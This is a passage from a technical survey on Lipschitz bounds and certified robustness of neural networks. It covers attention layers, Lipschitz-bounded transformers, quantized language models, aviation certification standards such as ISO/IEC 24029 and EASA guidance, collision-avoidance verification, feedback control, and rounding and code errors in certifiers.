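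The loss is much larger when the robustness of CIFAR-10 networks must be certified. Leino put the best certified robust accuracy in 2023 at about 60% for Euclidean changes of the sizes then in common use, while ordinary networks exceeded 95% on unaltered images. Part of this gap arises because certified networks misclassify more unaltered images. The rest comes from images that they classify correctly but for which robustness can't be certified.

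The gap is probably smaller now. Brau and colleagues report that adding artificially generated training images has since raised certified robust accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set adds about 5%. Robust accuracy is also well below 95% without any Lipschitz constraint. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best result against attacks on CIFAR-10, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. That figure is not certified and may refer to changes of a different size, so it can't be compared directly with the 60%.

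Published certificates also depend on correct software. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and co-authors checked GloRo's original code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than would be possible if the certificates were correct.

Huster and colleagues found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust, labeling all of these images correctly with a radius of 2.29. For MNIST, the corresponding radius is 2.03. This argument, like the similar one by Yang and co-authors, applies only to known images. Certified accuracy rises with more training data under the same kind of constraint, which suggests that much of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from the difficulty of learning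 a robust boundary from limited data. The autoencoder and crescent results show that the construction also matters. None of these experiments changes only the construction while holding the data, network size and required radius fixed on CIFAR-10, so it is unknown how much each factor contributes.

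## Transformers and language models

The upper bounds described so far apply to networks that multiply their inputs by fixed weight matrices. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, also contain attention layers, which multiply parts of the input by each other. Standard attention therefore has no finite global Lipschitz constant. To get a bound, an engineer has to limit the layer's inputs or change the layer.

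### Why attention has no global constant

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, an attention layer

1. computes a score for every token in the sequence by applying trained weights to the two tokens' vectors and taking their dot product,
2. uses softmax to turn the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1, and
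3. outputs the average of all the tokens under these attention weights, after applying further trained weights.

Dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs because its scores are products of two inputs, which get steeper without limit as the inputs grow, just as x² does. The softmax applied to these scores isn't the cause, since its Lipschitz constant is 1/2.

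Take three tokens that are single numbers, x, a and −a, with every trained weight set to 1 and no scaling of the scores. The first token's scores are x², ax and −ax, so the first output is

(x exp(x²) + a exp(ax) − a exp(−ax)) / (exp(x²) + exp(ax) + exp(−ax)).

At x = 0, the numerator is 0, its derivative is 1 + 2a², and the denominator is 3. The slope of the output is therefore (1 + 2a²)/3, which is 67 when a = 10 and 6,667 when a = 100. The slope grows without limit as a increases. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) uses the same idea to prove that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm, even when biases are added to the scores.

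The output changes steeply only over a narrow range of x. With a = 10, moving x from 0 to 0.01 moves the output by 0.67, but moving x to 1 brings the output only to about 10, because an average of the tokens can't exceed the largest token.

### Bounds over a limited region

If no token vector can be longer than some limit R, attention has a finite local constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for n tokens it is at most

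√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

in the Euclidean norm, where A combines the trained weights used for the scores and V contains those used for the average. For the three-token example, this gives about 625 when R = 10 and 62,450 when R = 100.

For long sequences of n tokens, the bound grows in proportion to √n. If every token gives nearly all its attention weight to the same token, moving that token by 1 moves all n outputs by about 1, for a total Euclidean change of about √n. Castin and colleagues prove that the worst case does grow at this rate for realistic sequence lengths.

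They also measured the gradient norm of single attention layers on passages of up to 100 tokens. In BERT, an older language model, the norm grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, so a passage four times as long raised it by about 40%. In a trained copy of GPT-2, another older model, the norm sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because longer passages also produced token vectors of greater magnitude. An engineer who samples only short texts may therefore underestimate the gradient norm for long ones.

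Transformers usually normalize each token vector before attention, which limits its length to a value that depends only on the trained weights. But normalization divides a vector by its length, so it can move two tiny vectors that point in opposite directions far apart. Adding a small number ε under the square root in the length formula limits this amplification. If ε is 0.00001, normalization can still amplify a change about 316 times, and if ε is 0, it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

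*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that restricting the inputs is not a significant limitation in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite. This guarantees a finite Lipschitz constant, but Kim and colleagues warn that it may be too large to be useful.

### Attention layers with a global bound

Kim and colleagues propose L2 attention, which scores a pair of tokens by the negative squared distance between them. It applies the same trained weights to both tokens, because with different weights the layer can still lack a finite Lipschitz constant.

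In the three-token example, the scores at x = 0 become 0, −a² and −a². When a = 10, the two distant tokens get almost no attention weight, and the slope falls from 67 to 1. For any a, the slope at x = 0 is at most about 1.65. For the ℓ∞ norm, the bound on the whole layer grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. With all trained weights equal to 1, the bound is 11.5 for 100 tokens and 18.7 for 1,000.

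To measure how much bounding attention's Lipschitz constant worsens performance, Kim and colleagues trained small models to predict text one character at a time. With a fixed learning rate, standard attention reached its lowest test loss, 1.017, with eight layers, and failed to train with more than ten. L2 attention reached 1.008 with twelve layers. A stricter version, which divides each attention layer by its bound so that the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, reached 1.029 with sixteen. With two layers, the losses were 1.061 for standard attention, 1.168 for L2 attention and 1.246 for the stricter version, so the restricted versions needed more layers to reach similar losses.

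### Training a whole transformer under a limit

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept a Lipschitz bound on the entire network throughout training. They limited the norm of the token vectors at the input and, after each training step, reduced any weight matrix norm that exceeded a set maximum. These two limits bound the inputs to every attention layer. The team also removed normalization and divided the attention scores by the dimension of the vectors instead of its square root.

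In a standard transformer, each block adds its output to its input, which can double the bound even if the block's own constant is 1. Newhouse and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average, which in a ten-block network gives weight 0.9 to each block's input and 0.1 to its output. The bound for the network then stays at 1 if every block has a constant of 1. If every block has a constant of 11, each multiplies the bound by 0.9 + 0.1 × 11 = 2, so the bound for the network is 1,024.

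The models have 145 million parameters and were trained on internet text. Accuracy here is the share of tokens in unseen text that the model predicts correctly from the preceding tokens.

| Lipschitz bound | Maximum weight norm | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 10¹⁰⁵ | 8 | 0.7 billion | 34.8% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 8 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 10¹³⁴ | 8 | 0.7 billion | 36.2% |
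| 10²⁶⁴ | 16 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary transformer) | no limit | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

A Lipschitz bound of 10 reduced accuracy by nearly half compared with the ordinary transformer. The model that matched the ordinary transformer's accuracy needed four times as much training text, and its bound is too large to guarantee anything useful. The results for this model size include no bound between 10 and 10¹⁰⁵, so they don't show how much accuracy would be lost with a bound of 100 or 1,000.

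A much smaller model, with about 2 million parameters, reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been carefully tuned. The accuracy can't be compared directly with the figures in the table because the task is different.

The huge bounds are probably very loose. In the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴, the largest internal value over 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. They ran adversarial attacks only on image classifiers, so it is unknown whether the limits made the language models more stable.

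The bound of 10 also uses an unusual norm. It measures each vector by its root-mean-square (RMS) size, which is the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries. A language model outputs one score for each possible next token. With 50,000 possible tokens, a single score can change by 2.2 while the RMS change is 0.01. A small bound in this norm therefore allows large changes in individual scores.

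### Distances between texts

A sentence can't change by arbitrarily small amounts the way a photograph's brightness can. Lipschitz bounds for language models therefore measure input changes as distances between embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.

Words with very different meanings can have embeddings that are close together. "Increase" and "decrease" occur in similar sentences, so a model may learn similar embeddings for them, even though swapping them reverses an instruction. The embeddings of two spellings of the same word may be farther apart. If the embeddings of "increase" and "decrease" are 0.5 apart and the model's outputs for them have to differ by 10, the model's Lipschitz constant must be at least 20. As with the pressure controller described earlier, a smaller constant would make the model worse at its task.

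A certified radius can also be too small to cover any edit. If the nearest other embedding is 0.8 away and the radius is 0.05, the certificate covers only vectors that correspond to no other text. Adding or deleting a word causes another difficulty because it changes the sequence's length. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) handles this by treating each sequence as a distribution of tokens and measuring the distance between the distributions.

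Another approach is to list the acceptable replacements for each word, such as synonyms and common misspellings, and find the combination that changes the output most. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, shows how to do this exactly for a single attention head, one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. Suppose the token whose output we are computing stays fixed, and let sⱼ be the score of token j and hⱼ its contribution to the quantity of interest. The head's output exceeds a target λ exactly when

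Σ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) > 0.

Each position has its own term in the sum, so we can choose the best replacement at each position separately. With 20 positions and six options for each, testing one value of λ takes 120 calculations, even though there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ combinations. The worst case is the value of λ at which the largest possible sum is 0.

Transformers that process images or sensor readings avoid the problem of meaning, because their inputs are already numbers that can change gradually.

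### Heavily quantized language models

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, while a 2-bit weight can take only four. Because quantization changes the weights, a Lipschitz bound computed for the original model doesn't automatically apply to the quantized one.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Is Not Enough*, studied how quantization affects smoothness. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each input token's embedding and averaged the norms of these gradients. This average does not bound the Lipschitz constant. When they quantized LLaMA-2-7B to 4, 3 and 2 bits, the gradients grew as the number of bits fell. The increase was already noticeable at 3 bits, although the loss had barely changed.

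They also tested the quantized model's next-token choices by adding each of its 40 highest-ranked choices to a text in turn and using the original model to evaluate the result. Quality fell faster down the ranking when the model had fewer bits, so the quantized models had fewer good alternatives to choose from.

To find out whether restoring smoothness helps, Xu and colleagues added a second goal to an existing 2-bit method, which was to keep the gradients close to those of the original model. The table gives the average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests:

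| Model | Original, 16 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits with gradient goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 62.01% | 46.03% | 46.67% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 64.61% | 51.15% | 51.51% |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 49.01% | 38.86% | 39.22% |

The gradient goal recovered only 3% to 4% of the accuracy lost to quantization. Xu and colleagues also trained three models of their own, with 0.4 to 1.7 billion parameters, whose weights could take only three values. A penalty on large gradients raised their average accuracy by 0.12 to 0.89 percentage points. Many of these scores are close to what guessing would achieve, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between training runs, so the gains could be due to chance.

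A much stronger penalty made a three-value model as smooth as its 16-bit counterpart but raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 97.4 to 130.6. Xu and colleagues recommend only moderate smoothing, as a supplement to numerical accuracy.

Their measure of smoothness is also open to doubt. In the models they trained themselves, the gradient at the embeddings was almost the same with 16-bit and three-value weights, and the difference appeared only in later layers. They conclude that the gradient at the embeddings can't reliably show a loss of smoothness, although they used it that way for LLaMA-2-7B. They ran no tests with altered inputs, so the study doesn't show whether quantization makes a model's answers less stable.

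### What researchers have certified

The most precise certificates cover individual attention heads. Ataei computed upper bounds for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small under changes to the normalized tokens that each head receives. For every head, the bound was tighter than the one from linear bound propagation, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. When the permitted change is small, halving it reduces the error in the bound to about a quarter. The certificates don't cover the whole model, where a change in one layer alters the inputs to all later layers.

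Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even for one attention head with two tokens, if all the tokens can vary within boxes. Earlier verifiers bound the scores and the softmax separately, and Ataei notes that none of them guarantees how close its bound is to the worst case.

Brau and colleagues report that no transformer for image classification has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The image classifier *LipNeXt* (2026) does not use attention because it "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control".

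The largest language model described here with an enforced Lipschitz bound on the whole network has 145 million parameters. None of the papers discussed in this section reports a large language model developer publishing a Lipschitz bound before releasing a model, but none surveys developers' release documents.

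## Use in engineering approval

Standards bodies and aviation regulators want evidence that a trained network is stable, but they mostly let the developer choose the method. None of the stability requirements described in this section sets a limit on a Lipschitz constant. Only the draft third part of ISO/IEC 24029 mentions the constant, and it recommends estimating it to compare models rather than proving a bound for approval. An engineer can still offer a proven bound as evidence that a network meets the more general requirements.

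### ISO/IEC 24029

Part 2 (2023) of the international standard ISO/IEC 24029, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a requirement. It defines stability as the extent to which a network's output "remains the same when its inputs are changed", and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies.

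Stability and sensitivity are defined as opposites. According to the notes on the definitions, a more stable network is less likely to change its output when the input change is noise, and a more sensitive one is less likely to change its output when the input change is informative. The second "less likely" contradicts the definition of sensitivity and was probably meant to be "more likely". On that reading, a good network is stable against noise and sensitive to information. The Lipschitz constant can't distinguish these two properties, because it limits the response to every change of a given size, whether it is noise or information.

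For a stability requirement under the standard, the developer can ask either whether the output's variation stays under a threshold or how large a domain the network is stable on. A local Lipschitz bound helps with both. Multiplying the bound by the size of the input change gives an upper limit on the variation, and combining it with the margin gives a certified radius, which defines a stable domain around one input.

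The requirement has to hold throughout a stated domain, so checking a set of test images is not enough. ISO/IEC allow developers to compare networks by such a criterion if the networks do the same task over the same domain and the criterion is used to prove the same objective for each. These conditions are close to those for comparing Lipschitz constants fairly, although they leave norms and units implicit. For a classifier, the objective is that the decision stays the same for every input in the domain. At a radius of 0.25, network C from the earlier comparison would pass, but network D's certificate would not reach that radius, even though D has the smaller constant.

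A formal method can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The methods in part 2 include solvers, such as the one LipMIP uses, and abstract interpretation, a family that includes the interval method. The standard gives them a place at four stages of a network's life:

- design and development, where one topic is whether the classes can be separated
- verification and validation, where developers cover parts of the input domain and measure the effect of perturbations
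- deployment
- operation and monitoring, where robustness may change

Part 3, which covers statistical methods, is still a draft and was at stage 40.60, the close of voting, on 28 April 2026. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), defines stability as output that doesn't change at all under specified perturbations, and sensitivity as output that changes but stays within a certain neighbourhood. The valve controller's tolerance of 2 percentage points would therefore count as stability under part 2 but as sensitivity under the draft.

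The draft describes a 2022 method that, like CLEVER, uses extreme value theory to estimate the local Lipschitz constant, and from it the smallest input change that could alter the network's decision. The draft recommends such methods only for comparing models and advises against using them alone as an absolute assessment. For other measures, such as the probability of failure, it requires the developer to set a threshold beforehand.

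Caution is justified, and even a comparison between networks can be misleading if one of them has masked gradients, as in Goodfellow's counterexample to CLEVER.

### EASA's stability objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out what it expects from developers in a concept paper, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. It isn't binding, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval. These are the objectives most relevant to stability:

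| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, for example when the training data or the random starting weights change |
| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model over its whole operational design domain |
| LM-13 | Verify the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera |
| IMP-06 | Verify that converting the model for its final hardware and software has not harmed its properties |
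| IMP-09 | Verify the stability of the converted model |

A Lipschitz bound is most relevant to EASA's objective LM-12, which concerns fluctuations in the input such as sensor noise. EASA expects applicants to meet this objective with verification cases that include ordinary conditions, edge cases and singular points. The objective doesn't mention Lipschitz bounds or require a mathematical proof. For another objective, LM-13, EASA calls formal methods promising but notes that current ones appear limited to local evaluations.

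LM-12 is demanding because it covers the "whole" range of inputs. That range is continuous, so finitely many tests can't cover it, but a Lipschitz bound can limit how much the network's output changes between tested inputs. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists, among the tools available to aircraft manufacturers, a related technique that uses gradients to find an upper bound on the outputs between training points.

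Suppose a valve controller reads three pressures between 0 and 10 bar, and an engineer tests every combination in steps of 0.2 bar. That takes 51³ = 132,651 tests. The inputs farthest from any test are at the centres of the grid's cells, at a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × √3 ≈ 0.17 bar. If the controller has a proven Lipschitz constant of 3 percentage points per bar, its output at any input is within 0.52 points of an output the engineer has checked. With five sensors, the same spacing would need about 345 million tests.

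This approach suits networks with few inputs, and Cofer makes a similar distinction. He suggests that small networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs could qualify for even the most critical functions, provided that the developer can justify the absence of unintended behaviour. He thinks networks that process images can't yet meet such objectives. EASA is more cautious. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept no machine-learning components at its two highest assurance levels, however small the network.

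Engineers also have to check how terms are defined. In AS6983, a draft aviation standard outlined in Cofer's slides, "stability" concerns small disturbances around training points and "robustness" concerns inputs near the boundary of the operational domain. Under these definitions, the attacks used to measure robust accuracy would mostly test stability.

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate without a person present.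 EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested questions for regulators to ask applicants, including how they have verified that the model generalizes and is robust. An applicant could cite a Lipschitz bound in response, but would not have to.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is working from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose a function with low safety impact and gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its operating domain and its training data. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how such evidence could show compliance. For a network this small, an engineer could add a local Lipschitz bound to the test results, but the bound can't show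 that the recommended altitudes are good.

### ForMuLA

EASA and Collins tried out formal methods in ForMuLA, a joint project that ended with a report in April 2023. Their example was a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error doesn't directly affect an aircraft in flight.

A network like this returns a number, so a stability property can limit how much the estimate changes for an input error of a given size. Cofer's outline of the project also lists robustness and monotonicity. A monotonicity property might require that the estimated life never rise as a measure of wear increases. An engineer can prove this from the sign of the gradient.

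A verification tool can prove a stability property without computing a Lipschitz constant. It bounds the output over the permitted input region, for example by bound propagation, and compares the result with the tolerance. Suppose sensor errors of up to 0.1 must not change the network's estimate by more than 5 hours. A direct proof of this requirement also covers errors of 0.05, but it still only limits the change to 5 hours. A Lipschitz bound of 50 hours per unit proves the same requirement and also limits the change to 2.5 hours for errors of 0.05.

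The direct proof can also succeed where the Lipschitz bound fails, as it would for the valve controller whose output changes steeply only over a very small range of inputs. The direct proof is therefore the better choice for a single fixed tolerance.

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that formal methods, supported by statistical techniques, provided concrete evidence about data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. EASA and Collins recommended no particular tools. Cofer names α,β-CROWN, NNV, Marabou and VeriNet as options for checking robustness and generalization. Cofer also says the bearing example became a benchmark in VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools.

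The ForMuLA project's results support using formal methods on a moderately sized network for ground maintenance, but don't establish that they work for larger networks. EASA names the tools' scalability as the main open challenge, especially for models with many inputs. It planned to use the results in MLEAP, a research project launched in May 2022 with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis.

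### Collision avoidance without a Lipschitz constant

Researchers often test verification tools on a set of small neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each network takes five inputs describing the speeds and relative positions of two aircraft and chooses one of five advisories, such as a left turn. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, has checked the stability of these networks by splitting the operating domain into small regions.

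A check of this kind doesn't need a Lipschitz constant. For each region, it bounds the differences between the advisories' scores. If the bounds show that one advisory scores better than the other four throughout the region, no change within the region can alter the network's choice. If they don't, the region may contain a point where the advisory changes, or the bounds may be too loose. Splitting the region again can show which is the case.

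Some regions will always remain undecided, because a useful network has to change its advisory somewhere. Dividing each of the five input ranges into ten parts gives 100,000 regions to check, and halving every side multiplies that number by 32. The boundary between two advisories is a four-dimensional surface, so the number of regions it crosses grows only about 16-fold. With exact bounds, each round of halving therefore cuts the undecided share of the domain roughly in half.

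The result is a map of the regions where the network's decisions are proven stable. An input well inside one of these regions has a certified radius equal to its distance from the region's edge. Inputs on either side of an edge may receive different advisories even if the network is proven stable in both regions, so the map doesn't guarantee stability across the whole domain.

An engineer can also compare two networks by the share of the domain that the check proves stable. Unlike the Lipschitz constant, this share doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but a network that always gives the same advisory would reach 100%.

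Safety may also depend on which advisory the network gives. Cofer describes an analysis that used the verification tool Marabou on a different collision-avoidance network, from Boeing. It showed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found a case in which the aircraft fails to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A Lipschitz bound couldn't have exposed this fault, because a network that never turns the aircraft is perfectly stable in the sense used here.

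### Feedback control

In a feedback loop, the controller's output changes the state of the system, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. The loop is stable if the state settles after a disturbance. A small Lipschitz constant for the controller can guarantee stability.

Suppose x is the distance of a tank's pressure from its target, and one time step changes it to

0.5x + 0.2u(x),

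where u is the controller. Without a controller, the distance halves at every step. To see what the controller can do, start the system from two different states, x and y. After one step, the distance between them is

|0.5(x − y) + 0.2(u(x) − u(y))| ≤ (0.5 + 0.2L)|x − y|,

where L is the controller's Lipschitz constant. If L is below 2.5, the factor 0.5 + 0.2L is below 1, so the two states move closer together at every step. If the controller also returns 0 when the pressure is on target, then the target is one possible path of the system, and every other path approaches it.

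This also settles how far sensor errors can build up, which a bound for a single pass through the network leaves open. If the controller reads the state with an error of up to e, each step adds at most 0.2Le to the distance from the error-free path, while the existing distance shrinks by the factor above. Starting from the same state, the distance therefore never exceeds 0.2Le / (0.5 − 0.2L). Here are the results for e = 0.1:

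| L | Factor per step | Steps until a disturbance falls below 10% | Largest effect of sensor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 7 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 22 | 0.40 |
| 2.4 | 0.98 | 114 | 2.40 |

In a feedback loop, raising the network's Lipschitz constant from 1 to 2 can make the guaranteed limit on the effect of sensor errors six times as large. A smaller bound on the constant can therefore reduce that limit more than proportionally.

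The limit of 2.5 can't be relaxed if the Lipschitz constant is all we know. The controller u(x) = 2.5x has a constant of 2.5 and leaves every state unchanged, and u(x) = 3x, with a constant of 3, makes the state grow by 10% per step. But u(x) = −3x also has a constant of 3, and it is far better than having no controller, because it shrinks the state to a tenth of its size and reverses its sign in one step.

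The difference arises because the Lipschitz constant L does not include the sign of the controller's slope. In this example, the loop is stable if the slope stays within a range strictly between −7.5 and 2.5. The interval method gives lower and upper limits for the slope, so it can prove stability for many controllers that fail the test on L. This matters in practice because a controller normally counteracts the error, which gives it a negative slope.

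A local bound is enough if the state can't leave the region where the bound holds. If the controller's Lipschitz constant is below 2.5 for states between −1 and 1, and the controller returns 0 at the target, a state that starts in that range stays in it. Sensor errors make this harder because both the actual and the measured state have to stay inside the region.

When a system has several states, matrices replace the numbers 0.5 and 0.2, and the simple test based on their norms can fail even when the system is stable. For example, in a system with no controller input, the first state might become 0.5x₁ + x₂ and the second 0.5x₂. Both states decay to zero, but the matrix has a Euclidean norm of 1.21, so the test fails even for L = 0. Measuring the second state in units a tenth as large lowers the norm to 0.55, and the test succeeds. Engineers can use semidefinite programming, as LipSDP does,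 to search for a suitable way of measuring distance.

Sampling is less reliable for systems that run in a loop. The draft of part 3 treats whether a system can reach a dangerous state as a variation on stability and sensitivity, with sequences of inputs instead of single inputs. ISO/IEC warn that statistical tests can miss some of the sequences that lead to a dangerous state, and recommend these tests only when the output space is small enough and the sample of sequences is large enough.

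### Rounding on the deployed machine

The proofs described so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A network may also run on different hardware from the machine that trained it, often at lower numerical precision. Murray's 2026 paper *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* is about this difference between the arithmetic assumed in a certificate and the arithmetic the running code performs.

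A one-neuron network shows how a valid proof can fail. For inputs between 0 and 1, the function

ReLU(x + 1000) − 1000

is equal to x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Now run it in the common 16-bit format, which can represent only multiples of 0.5 between 512 and 1,024. For x = 0.24, the sum 1000.24 rounds to 1000 and the output is 0. For x = 0.26, the sum 1000.26 rounds to 1000.5 and the output is 0.5. An input change of 0.02 has changed the output by 0.5, which is 25 times as much.

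The order of addition also affects the result. In the same format, adding 0.2 to 1000 and then adding another 0.2 gives 1000, because each sum rounds back down to 1000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.4, and adding that to 1000 gives 1000.5 after rounding. Two devices can therefore produce different outputs from identical weights if they add the numbers in different orders.

To repair the guarantee, the engineer needs a proven limit E on how far the computed output can be from the exact one, throughout the region. If the input changes by δ, the computed output then changes by at most

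L‖δ‖ + 2E,

because rounding can affect both outputs. In the one-neuron example, E is 0.25, so the limit for a change of 0.02 is 0.52, just above the actual 0.5. For a valve controller with L = 3, a sensor error of 0.5 bar and a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the rounding error can be at most 0.25 points.

For a classifier, let E limit the error in each score. Rounding can then distort the gap between two scores by up to 2E at the original input and by another 2E at the changed one. In the Euclidean norm, the certified radius becomes

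(m − 4E) / (√2 L),

where m is the computed margin. With m = 4, L = 10 and E = 0.1, the radius falls from 0.28 to 0.25. A prediction with a margin of 0.3 loses its certificate entirely. The engineer also has to show that no value in the calculation exceeds the largest number the format can store, which is 65,504 for 16 bits.

Approval documents cover this problem in general terms. EASA asks applicants to validate every change to a trained model, including a change of number format, and to assess differences between the training platform and the final verification platform. It expects applicants to need specific methods, such as formal methods, to show that the model has kept its properties. The draft of part 3 recommends statistical methods for the same purpose and requires developers to consider the arithmetic of each operation and any reordering. Statistical tests can reveal a typical loss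 of accuracy but may miss rare inputs like those in the example, so a certificate needs a proven E.

### Errors in the certifier

The program that computes a certificate can also be wrong. In 2025, Tobler and co-authors checked GloRo's original code and found it unsound, although the theorem behind it was correct.

This kind of error can also occur when code uses an approximation where the theorem requires an upper bound. Power iteration approaches a matrix's norm from below. For the matrix used earlier, which triples one coordinate and leaves the other alone, the first estimate was 2.236 and the true norm is 3. A program that used the first estimate for three such layers would calculate a product of 11.2 instead of 27. With a margin of 4, it would certify a radius of 0.25, although the correct product supports only 0.10.

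A safer method multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, takes the Frobenius norm of the result, and then takes the square root. For the example matrix this gives √(√(9² + 1²)) = 3.009. Squaring the product before taking the Frobenius norm, and then taking the fourth root, gives 3.00006. In exact arithmetic, the result is never below the true norm, however early the program stops. On a real machine, the program must also round every step of the bound upwards and every step of the radius downwards.

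Tobler and co-authors wrote a certifier and formally verified its code, so its guarantee rests on a machine-checked proof about the program as well as on the theorem. An engineer who can't do this can at least run adversarial attacks on a sample of certified inputs, within their certified radii. A single successful attack proves there is an error in the bound, the arithmetic or the code, but failed attacks don't prove that all three are correct.
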